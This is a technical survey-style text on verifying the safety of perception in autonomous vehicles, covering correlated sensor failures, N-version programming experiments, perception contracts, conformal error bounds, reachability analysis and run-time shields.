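Suppose that two sensors each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles, and the car brakes if either of them detects one. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors at once. With $p$ for the miss rate and $\beta$ for the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is approximately

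$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081$$

The probability that both sensors err together is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent sensors. Almost all of it comes from common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes both sensors err, so adding a third sensor with the same weakness would barely help.

The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the first. In the fog example, the car with one camera has a collision probability of 0.026 per obstacle. Adding a second camera with the same miss rates, whose errors are independent of the first camera's given the weather, reduces this only to about 0.0067, because both cameras do badly in fog. Adding a radar with the same average miss rates that is unaffected by fog reduces it to about 0.0001. The second camera and the radar would score equally well on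 a standard accuracy test.

Different kinds of sensors can still fail together. Possenti and colleagues point out that software that combines sensor readings often assumes the sensors' faults are independent. This is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar, and less reasonable when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the readings are combined. Sensors that have drifted out of alignment can each appear to work normally even though their measurements no longer refer to the same place.

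### Mobileye's argument for separate subsystems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has relied heavily on redundancy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that a company would need on the order of a billion hours of data to show directly that a perception system makes a dangerous error less than once in a billion hours. It therefore proposes building three subsystems with different sensors or methods, testing each one separately, and going with the majority. The car then makes a dangerous error only if at least two subsystems are wrong at once.

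They did not assume that the subsystems are perfectly independent. They assumed that for some modest number $c$,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) \leq c \times P(\text{one is wrong}) \times P(\text{the other is wrong})$$

There are three pairs of subsystems, so if each subsystem is wrong with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $3cp^2$. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, this bound is $3c \times 10^{-10}$, which meets the target if $c$ is no more than about 3. Each subsystem would then need an estimated number of test examples on the order of 100,000 instead of a billion.

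"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" acknowledges that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that it tends to cause different errors. In heavy rain, a camera may miss a real object, while a lidar may report an object that isn't there because its laser pulses bounce off the drops. Mobileye later developed True Redundancy, a system with one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar.

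The result depends heavily on $c$. In the example with two sensors that share a tenth of their misses, $c$ is 100. If engineers improved each sensor until it missed only 1 in 100,000 obstacles, but the sensors still shared a tenth of their misses, $c$ would rise to 10,000.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s. Some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. They hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

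Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this should have happened only about 127 times if the failures were independent.

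Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

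The mathematics of this idea is simple. Let $\theta$ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The chance that two programs, chosen separately, both fail is the average of $\theta^2$, and

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be $E[\theta]^2$. The actual probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common, even if the teams work separately. Fog similarly makes two cameras more likely to fail together. If the programs come from different methods, with difficulties $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the covariance of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Two methods that tend to fail on different inputs could therefore fail together less often than if their failures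 were independent. This is the best theoretical argument for combining a camera with a radar.

Supporters of N-version programming rejected the experiment. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, dismissed it as a test of a "casual programming process", and he and his former students argued that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence. A group led by NASA did test 20 programs developed under a stricter process, and it also found that failures were not independent.

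Redundancy greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and groups of three with majority voting failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 1 in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 40.

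Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies wrote the 48 accepted programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a prediction of about 115. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

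These programs all received identical inputs, whereas a camera and a radar receive different signals from the same scene. The experiments are therefore closer to several networks using one sensor. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of such networks were correlated. According to the paper, this result does not directly apply to sensors that work on different physical principles, but their independence can't be taken for granted either.

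### How often cameras and lidar miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. Their counts make it possible to compare the joint misses with what independence would predict:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss in the data |
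|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

At every distance, the detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent, so distance can't be the only shared cause. Small and partly hidden objects are probably difficult for both. When a pedestrian was far away and reflected few of the lidar's laser pulses, both detectors missed the person 82% of the time. These shared misses weaken the argument that cameras and lidar make different kinds of errors, at least for misses outside bad weather.

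The miss rates are much higher than those of a working robotaxi. Cao and colleagues ran research detectors on single moments, counted an object as missed if its estimated position was too far off, and did not use radar. The dependence between the errors is more informative than the rates, although it may also differ in a better system.

In Mobileye's terms, $c$ is about 1.5 for all distances together, which would be low enough for the argument to work. But it rises from 1.2 beyond 50 metres to 1.8 within 10 metres, where misses are rarest. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since $c$ can't be much above 1 when both detectors miss most objects. Over the same range, the share of lidar misses that the camera also misses falls from 94% to 33%. Neither $c$ nor this share stays constant as the detectors improve, so these data don't show what either would be when a miss happens once in 100,000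 hours.

Measuring the dependence directly at such low rates would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose that two subsystems each make one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, and the target for both together is one in a billion hours. To meet the target, at most 1 in 10,000 of either subsystem's errors can coincide with an error by the other. To check this, engineers would have to observe at least 10,000 errors, which would take a billion hours of driving, the amount that separate testing was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches the same conclusion about separately written programs, and adds that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

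Engineers can make better use of their driving time by deliberately looking for shared causes, for example by testing all the sensors in fog, at night and slightly misaligned. If two subsystems rarely fail together even in conditions that are hard for both, the case for a small $c$ is stronger. Such tests can measure the effect of every shared cause the engineers think of, but they put no upper limit on the effect of the others.

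## Can perception error be bounded without modelling how it arises?

If a controller keeps the car safe as long as every perception error stays within half a metre, it does not matter whether the errors come from fog, a dirty lens or the network, or whether they occur alone or in a run of fifty. Engineers who take this approach don't need to know which errors share a cause, but they do have to prove that the closed loop is safe under the bound and find out how reliably perception stays within it.

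### How much error can a controller tolerate?

Suppose a car corrects half of its estimated distance from the lane centre at every step. If the true distance is $d$ and the estimate is $d + e$, the next distance is

$$d' = d - \tfrac{1}{2}(d+e) = \tfrac{1}{2}(d-e)$$

The car has to stay within 1 metre of the centre, so $d - e$ must be between $-2$ and 2. On the centre line, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. If the car is 1 metre to the right, an overestimate of up to 3 metres is harmless, but an underestimate of more than 1 metre makes the car steer further right and leave the permitted area. An error bound of 1 metre in either direction works at every permitted position.

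A perception contract is a bound of this kind, and it can vary with the state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it through a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates for each true state $x$. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the perception component's estimate is in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the closed loop is safe even if perception returns the worst estimate in $M(x)$ every time.

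If both conditions hold, the real system is safe. Engineers have known for decades how to analyse correctness, which depends only on the controller and the dynamics. They have to test conformance, which depends on the network. Mitra and colleagues point out that nobody can verify it formally, because the contract compares the estimate with the true state of the world, not with the image's pixels.

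An earlier paper, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019), bounded the error near each of the network's training examples by assuming a limit on how quickly the error can change with position. If the error is 0.2 metres in one position and grows by at most 0.1 metres for every metre travelled, then two metres away it is at most 0.4 metres. But engineers have to estimate that limit from data too.

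Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, started instead from how much perception error the controller could tolerate. Their simulated electric car kept to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they worked out the network's typical estimate and how far an estimate could be from it before the controller broke the safety requirement. A program-checking tool confirmed that the controller's code met the requirement when estimates stayed within these limits. In several of the smallest cells, the network's estimates were within the limit for more than 90% of images.

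The share was very low when the car was already centred and pointing straight ahead. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car's deviation never increase, which is stricter than requiring the car to stay in the lane. In the example above, their requirement would be $\tfrac{1}{2}|d-e| \leq |d|$, which allows no error when $d$ is zero, even though a perfectly centred car is in no danger. A low share can therefore result from the strictness of the requirement rather than from a poor network.

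In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) generated contracts automatically and found that these contracts also worked well on images collected while the systems were running.

### Landing an aircraft under a contract

Li and colleagues applied contracts to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, and the aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

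The algorithm begins with a wide range of light levels and sun angles. It samples images, fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, and computes every position the aircraft could reach under that contract. If any of these positions are outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and repeats the process. After 12 rounds, it found a range of conditions in which the aircraft provably stays inside the boxes if the estimates stay within the contract.

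Surprisingly, some of the dropped conditions were in normal daylight, when the sun at certain angles caused so much glare that the network could not find its points on the runway. The same angles caused no trouble in dimmer light because the sun made up for the missing light. Li and colleagues simulated ten landings in the dropped conditions, and the aircraft left the boxes in eight.

Li, Ji and colleagues later generalised these contracts so they can also prove that a system is stable, meaning it settles towards its intended path.

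### When the bound holds only most of the time

The landing contract held for 92.4% of the sampled images, but the proof assumes it holds for every image. One simulated landing involves about 1,000 images, so about 76 of them would violate the contract, and the proof would apply to practically no landings. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the permitted conditions. Violations were less frequent in these flights, at about 1.4% of the estimates, or roughly 14 per landing.

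All 30 simulated landings were safe anyway, and in 29 of them the aircraft stayed within the positions the algorithm had computed. This is probably because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every step, and because a single bad estimate moves the aircraft only slightly before the next one corrects it. But the evidence of safety then comes from the simulations rather than the proof, and 30 runs are not much evidence. Even with no failures, the failure rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

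Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the 92.4% as the probability of a safe landing, because the percentage depends on which conditions the engineers sampled and how often. The percentage is also measured per image, whereas safety depends on the whole landing. If each landing involves 1,000 images, a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 images would be enough, by the union bound, for the proof to apply to at least 99% of landings.

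A vehicle in operation doesn't know its true state, so it can't check its own contract. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore work backwards from an estimate to the true states that could have produced it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound with a known probability of holding, and it works for any distribution of errors. Suppose engineers have measured 99 past errors and sorted them by size. The next error can fall into any of 100 places: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the old ones, all 100 places are equally likely. The new error exceeds the 95th smallest only if it falls into one of the top five places, so the 95th smallest error is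 a bound that holds with a probability of 95%. For $n$ past errors and a permitted failure probability of $\alpha$, the bound is the error at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A vehicle needs error bounds that hold at every step. For all of them to hold with 95% probability over a 50-step run, the union bound allows a failure probability of 0.1% at each step. The formula then gives a position within the list only if there are at least 999 past errors for each step. With exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error measured at that step. These errors must come from 999 separate runs, because errors from the same run are not independent.

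Engineers can avoid the union bound by recording only the largest error in each run. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these maximums bounds every error in the next run with 95% probability. The errors within a run can depend on one another in any way, so the bound holds even if a lens stays dirty for the whole run. However, the worst moment determines the bound for the entire run. If a car always gets poor estimates as it passes a reflective wall, the engineers have to assume equally poor estimates everywhere else.

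### Why the controller matters

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new error from the old ones is called exchangeability. It requires every ordering of the errors, including the new one, to be equally likely. Independent errors from the same distribution meet this requirement. Errors in consecutive images usually don't, but whole runs can be exchangeable even if the images within them are not.

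A controller that reacts to perception can break exchangeability between runs. Suppose engineers collect data with a human driver, who keeps the car within 10 centimetres of the lane centre, where the network's errors are small. The controller instead steers by the network's estimates, so an error pushes the car away from the centre into positions the human never visited. The errors there may be larger, and the old data no longer bound them.

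Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by collecting data with the same controller that the guarantee covers. But if engineers respond to a small error bound by letting the car drive faster, the car will visit different states and they will need new data. Some conformal methods tolerate a limited mismatch between the data and the conditions of use, but their bounds are wider.

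### From error bounds to reachable states

Reachability analysis computes every state the vehicle could reach. It starts with the set of possible initial states, works out where the vehicle could be one step later given any error within the bound, and repeats this for each step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within the bound.

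Suppose the car in the lane example starts within 0.2 metres of the centre, and the estimates are wrong by at most 0.4 metres. A car within $w$ metres of the centre will be within $\tfrac{1}{2}(w + 0.4)$ metres after one step. The limits after the first three steps are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375 metres, and later limits approach 0.4. Real vehicles have more complicated dynamics, so tools such as Verisig, which Geng and colleagues use, describe each set of possible states with polynomials and add a margin for the approximation error.

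The calculation itself contains no probabilities. They come in through the error bounds. Let $v_k$ be the perception error at step $k$, $b_k$ its bound, $x_k$ the true state and $X_k$ the computed set. Then

$$\Pr[\,|v_k| \leq b_k \text{ for all } k\,] \geq 1-\alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\,x_k \in X_k \text{ for all } k\,] \geq 1-\alpha$$

The proof takes one line. The sets contain every state the vehicle can reach while errors stay within their bounds. The vehicle can therefore leave the sets only if an error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

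### Bounds that vary with the state

Now suppose the errors in the lane example are at most 0.1 metres while the car is within 0.3 metres of the centre, and up to 0.4 metres elsewhere. A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre will be within 0.15 metres after one step and 0.125 after two, and this bound approaches 0.1. The car therefore never reaches the positions where errors can be as large as 0.4 metres. Using the single bound of 0.4 metres everywhere gave a final range four times as wide.

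Geng and colleagues' method uses this effect. It divides the possible states into regions and records each run's largest error in each region. Conformal prediction then gives each region its own bound, so the union bound has to cover only the regions rather than every step. For an overall probability of 95%, separate bounds for 90 steps would require at least 1,799 runs, whereas 139 runs are enough for seven regions that share the permitted 5% equally.

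To choose the regions, Geng and colleagues look for boundaries that minimize

$$\sum_{i} \ \sum_{\text{data points in region } i} \gamma^{t}\, w_i\, \eta_i$$

where $\eta_i$ is the error bound in region $i$, $w_i$ is the number of data points there, and $t$ is the time step of each data point. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so early steps count for more, because an early error has more time to grow in the reachability analysis. Large bounds matter most in regions that the vehicle visits often.

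Because no simple formula gives the best boundaries, Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for them. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random divisions. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half, then combines and randomly alters them to make new ones. It can also divide the permitted 5% unevenly among regions, since allowing slightly more violations in a region with a few huge errors can make that region's bound much smaller.

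The method chooses the regions with one set of runs and calculates the final bounds with another. If it used the same runs for both, it could pick regions whose errors happened to be small in those runs, and the 95% probability would no longer hold.

### Merging branches

A set of possible states often overlaps several regions with different error bounds, and the tool then has to track each part separately. The controller can cause similar splits. In one experiment, a small racing car always steers fully left or fully right, so the calculation branches whenever the estimate could lead to either. The number of branches can grow exponentially.

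Geng and colleagues therefore limit the number of branches. When the limit is exceeded, the tool groups branches whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one larger set that contains all of it. The guarantee remains valid, but it becomes less precise because the larger set may include states that the car can't reach.

For the racing car, the calculation with a maximum of 25 branches took 49 hours and guaranteed only that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the walls. Raising the maximum to 100 branches increased the guaranteed distance to 21 centimetres, but the calculation took 109 hours. With a maximum of 500, it took 336 hours and the distance did not increase further, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches multiply.

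### Results on two small vehicles

Geng and colleagues compared their method with a time-based one that Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann published in 2024. The 2024 method gives each time step its own bound, but avoids the union bound by weighting the errors at different steps and taking the largest weighted error in each run.

They tested both methods on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. In Mountain Car, a neural network estimates the car's position from blurred images. They collected 4,000 runs for each vehicle and aimed for bounds that hold in 95% of runs. The table compares the solutions with the smallest reachable sets, and its set sizes are totals over all time steps.

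| | State-based bounds | Time-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: greatest width at any step | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
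| Racing car: test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: verification time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the state-based sets were 21% smaller in total than the time-based sets, but took more than five times as long to compute. The state-based method beat every time-based result only with four or more regions. With only two, the total width was at least 9.5, far worse than the time-based result.

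For the racing car, the difference in area was only about half a percent, and the guaranteed distance from the walls increased by about a centimetre. The comparison is slightly unfair to the state-based method, because its bounds held in more than the required 95% of test runs, while the time-based bounds held in just under 95%. Geng and colleagues think the union bound over the regions makes their bounds wider than necessary.

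A 95% guarantee lets the racing car leave the computed sets in one run out of 20, which would be far too often on a public road. The guarantee also holds only if the model of the car's motion is correct, and this model leaves out skidding.

### A simple stand-in for a whole driving system

In *QuantiVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) treat the entire driving system as a black box and look only at how close the car gets to other road users, without bounding perception errors.

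The tool QuantiVA describes a traffic scenario with up to 12 numbers, such as another vehicle's speed, the density of the fog and the height of the sun. For each choice of numbers $\theta$, a simulation gives the smallest distance $\rho(\theta)$ between the car and anything it could hit. QuantiVA trains a neural network $f$ to predict this distance, as a surrogate model of the driving system. The network has two layers of 50 neurons, which is small enough for existing verification tools.

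The next step is to measure how far the surrogate can be wrong. The tool compares $f(\theta)$ with $\rho(\theta)$ in $K$ random scenarios and takes the largest difference, $\lambda$. If

$$K \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

then with confidence of at least $1-\eta$, the difference exceeds $\lambda$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all scenarios. Li, Qin and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and $\eta$ to 0.001, for which the formula requires 1,582 scenarios. This is more than necessary for a surrogate that is already fixed. By the same reasoning as for a detector that misses nothing in 300 images, 688 scenarios would be enough.

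Finally, a verification tool checks whether $f(\theta) - \lambda$ is at least the required 0.2 metres for every $\theta$ in the chosen range. If so, the driving system is "probably approximately correct", which is another nested guarantee. The system may come too close in up to 1% of scenarios ("approximately"), and there is a 0.1% chance that the sampled scenarios were misleading ("probably").

Li, Qin and colleagues tested Interfuser, an AI driving system, in five types of scenario, four of them at two locations each. They certified five of the nine cases, two completely and others only partly or with a weaker result. At one location, for example, they could certify emergency braking only when the sun was in the upper half of its range. In scenarios where another vehicle cut in or ran a red light, QuantiVA found collisions or near misses. An unusually large $\lambda$ also alerted the researchers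 to cases in which the car stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, or braked again each time it started moving.

The weaker result applies when the proof fails but none of the sampled scenarios was unsafe. It supports the same claim, with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of scenarios are safe, and needs no surrogate. But the surrogate also shows which combinations of speed and weather are dangerous, and how dangerous they are.

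The 1% is an average over the scenarios the engineers sample, so the risk in thick fog could be much higher. The method also assumes that the same $\theta$ always produces the same simulation, including the behaviour of other road users.

### When is a Markov model stronger?

A Markov model needs an error rate for each state and an assumption about how errors at different steps are related. A conformal bound for a whole run needs neither, but it requires complete runs of the finished system in representative conditions.

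Suppose engineers record 999 complete approaches by the braking car, a tenth of them in fog, and count the misses in each, meaning the times the car fails to detect the obstacle before it succeeds. Three misses mean a collision, which happens in about 26 of the runs. The engineers can guarantee safety with a probability of 95%, because the 950th smallest count is at most two, but not with a probability of 99%, because the 990th smallest is three. Both conclusions are correct, since the true probability of safety is 97.4%, and the engineers didn't have to consider fog to reach them. A Markov chain with the average miss rates and independent errors would have given 99.6%.

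If the errors are independent, the Markov chain needs far less data than conformal prediction. A car that misses an obstacle with a probability of 1 in 100 at each of three distances collides once in a million approaches, and engineers can measure a miss rate of 1 in 100 with a few thousand images. Conformal prediction would need at least 999,999 runs to support the same claim, because the permitted failure probability can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ runs.

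Error bounds work well for small errors that are always present, such as a lane position that is off by a few centimetres, but badly for rare, large ones. If one image in 1,000 produces an error of 5 metres, independently of the others, 63% of runs with 1,000 images contain at least one such error. A bound that holds for 95% of runs must then be at least 5 metres, and the reachability analysis has to allow for an error of that size at every step. The analysis would therefore include runs in which the car leaves its lane, even if a single bad image hardly moves it. A Markov model uses the large error's actual frequency and accounts for the car's ability to recover.

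Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called PACTI that combines the two approaches. The engineer specifies how likely the whole system must be to meet its safety requirement, and PACTI derives a contract for the perception component, expressed as a confusion matrix. The contract allows occasional errors, even some that lead to an unsafe outcome, as long as the overall probability of safety meets the specified level. Engineers can compare this matrix with the one they measured.

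## What can a vehicle do at run time about its own misperception?

A vehicle has no access to its true state, but it can track how likely each possible state is. Engineers call these probabilities the vehicle's belief, and the software updates them with Bayes' rule after every observation.

Suppose that one in five of the braking car's approaches has an obstacle. At long range, the detector misses an obstacle with probability 0.4 and reports one that isn't there with probability 0.05. If it reports nothing, the probability of an obstacle is now

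$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.095$$

A report of a clear road only halves the probability of an obstacle, whereas a detection would raise it to 0.75. If the engineers know only that the miss rate is between 0.3 and 0.5, the probability after a clear report is between about 0.073 and 0.116.

Two more non-detections, at medium and short range, would lower the belief to about 0.001 if misses were independent. With the occasional fog from the earlier example, the correct figure is about 0.008. Software that updates its belief using average miss rates is therefore overconfident after several misses in a row, when the car is closest to the obstacle.

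### Partially observable models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process whose state is hidden from the controller. Besides the states, actions and transition probabilities, it has a list of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. For a perception component, the observation probabilities come from the confusion matrix. The controller must base its choice of actions on the history of actions and observations, and the belief summarises everything in that history relevant to the choice.

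Checking a particular controller with finite memory is no harder than before, because adding its memory to the state gives a Markov chain. Finding the best result that any controller could achieve is much harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process with no time limit, the best action for reaching a goal depends only on the current state, so there are finitely many strategies to compare. In a POMDP, it depends on the belief, which can take infinitely many values. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable without a time limit, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some strategy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. There is no general limit on how much history the strategy might need.

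With a finite horizon, the number of histories is finite, so an algorithm can in principle try every strategy. But two actions and two possible observations per step already give about a trillion histories of 20 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the finite-horizon problem belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Practical tools therefore approximate the solution. They can consider only controllers with a small memory, which gives a level of safety that is certainly achievable. They can also solve an easier problem in which the controller sees more than it really does, which gives an upper limit on the achievable safety.

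### A shield for uncertain error rates

A shield is a run-time component that blocks actions which could violate a safety bound. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents one for vehicles whose perception error rates are known only from limited data.

Most of the preparation happens before the vehicle moves. Engineers calculate Clopper–Pearson intervals for the whole confusion matrix, with a joint confidence level of $\lambda$. They also need a shield designed for perfect perception, which lists, for each true state, the actions that keep the vehicle inside a chosen safe set at the next step with probability at least $\gamma$.

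The shield tracks a set of beliefs instead of a single one, because each combination of error rates within the intervals leads to a different belief. The exact set soon becomes unmanageable, since the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal's shield therefore stores only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. These limits define a larger set, which contains every belief that the error-rate intervals allow and some others. The shield permits an action only if, for every belief in this larger set, the probability that the action is on the list for the true state is at least $\beta$.

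For the braking car, suppose that continuing at full speed is on the list only if there is no obstacle, and that $\beta$ is 0.9. With a miss rate of exactly 0.4, the probability of a clear road after one non-detection is 0.905, so the car may continue. With a miss rate between 0.3 and 0.5, the probability could be as low as 0.884, so the shield blocks the action.

The guarantee for $H$ steps is

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \geq (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \geq \lambda$$

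The guarantee requires that the true error rates lie inside the intervals, which happens for at least a share $\lambda$ of data sets, and that the model of the vehicle's motion is correct. If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in the safe set and takes a listed action stays in that set with probability at least $\gamma$. The error rates may change from step to step as long as they remain inside the intervals, so the guarantee covers some dependence between errors, but not the fog example, where the long-range miss rate rises to 0.85.

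The bound also weakens quickly over more steps. With $\beta$ at 0.95 and $\gamma$ at 1, it guarantees only a 0.36 probability of staying safe for 20 steps. To guarantee a probability of 0.99, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.9995.

### Results in four simulations

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on four simulated systems, with 200 runs for each setting. For the taxiing aircraft, they used real error data from TaxiNet. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with very little information about its position. CartPole is a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, and Refuel is a grid in which the robot can also run out of fuel. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table shows each shield's results at the threshold that gave the fewest failures, when error rates were drawn at random from the intervals.

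| System | States / observations | Latest observation only | Single belief | Set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 8.5% failed, 91.5% stuck | 35.5% failed, 15.5% stuck | 25.5% failed, 21.5% stuck |
| Obstacle | 50 / 3 | 1% failed, 99% stuck | 16% failed, 52.5% stuck | 5.5% failed, 80.5% stuck |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | 1.5% failed, 0% stuck | 1.5% failed, 0% stuck | Too slow |
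| Refuel | 344 / 29 | 0% failed, 97.5% stuck | 0% failed, 84% stuck | Too slow |

On TaxiNet, a shield that tracked a set of beliefs failed about ten fewer times per hundred runs than one that tracked a single belief. However, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs safely at a slightly looser threshold, while the set-based shield never exceeded 53% in this test. The set-based shield's failure rate of one in four is still far too high for an aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mainly to the network, since a shield can't recover information missing from the observations.

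CartPole needed no elaborate shield because each observation almost identifies the state. In Refuel, the simplest shield did best at a low threshold, where it completed 97% of runs, failed in 3% and never got stuck.

An older shield by Carr and colleagues tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. It left 91% of TaxiNet runs and 99% of Obstacle runs stuck, because a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can block an action just as a state with a probability of one half can. In a separate TaxiNet test with simulated images, a shield based on conformal prediction had the lowest failure rate, at 12.5%, but 85.5% of its runs got stuck.

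The set-based shield took 83 milliseconds per decision for TaxiNet, compared with about 9 microseconds for the shield that tracks a single belief. A version that needs less computation tracks 500 sample beliefs and ran on all four systems. It failed in 26.5% of TaxiNet runs, almost the same rate as the full method, but it has no guarantee because the samples can miss the worst belief.

### Designing the controller around the network's errors

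*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that accounts for perception errors while the controller is being designed, whereas a shield corrects the controller afterwards. DeepDECS also uses run-time checks on the network. One check passes if the network's confidence, after a statistical correction, is at least 0.8. Another passes if no small change to the input would alter the classification. The engineers make a separate confusion matrix for each combination of check results, and the controller can respond differently to each combination.

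In their main example, a robot moves between waypoints and may collide with another robot. A network predicts whether it is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. Of 49,000 test inputs, 59% passed the confidence check. When there was no danger, the network was right for 95% of the inputs that passed and only 50% of those that failed. In the model, a quarter of encounters are on a collision course. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

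| Network's prediction | Confidence check | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Passed | 2% |
| No collision | Failed | 10% |
| Collision | Failed | 46% |
| Collision | Passed | 82% |

The check reduces the number of times the robot must wait to reach a low collision rate. In the model, another robot is nearby 80% of the time. A controller that goes whenever the network predicts no collision collides at 2.8% of waypoints and waits 0.46 times per waypoint on average. If it also waits whenever the check fails, collisions fall to 1.2% and average waits rise to 0.81. Without the check, the controller could reach 1.2% only by waiting at random after many of the "no collision" predictions, for an average of about 2.5 waits. These figures assume that each encounter after a wait is independent of the last, which is optimistic if the other robot is standing still.

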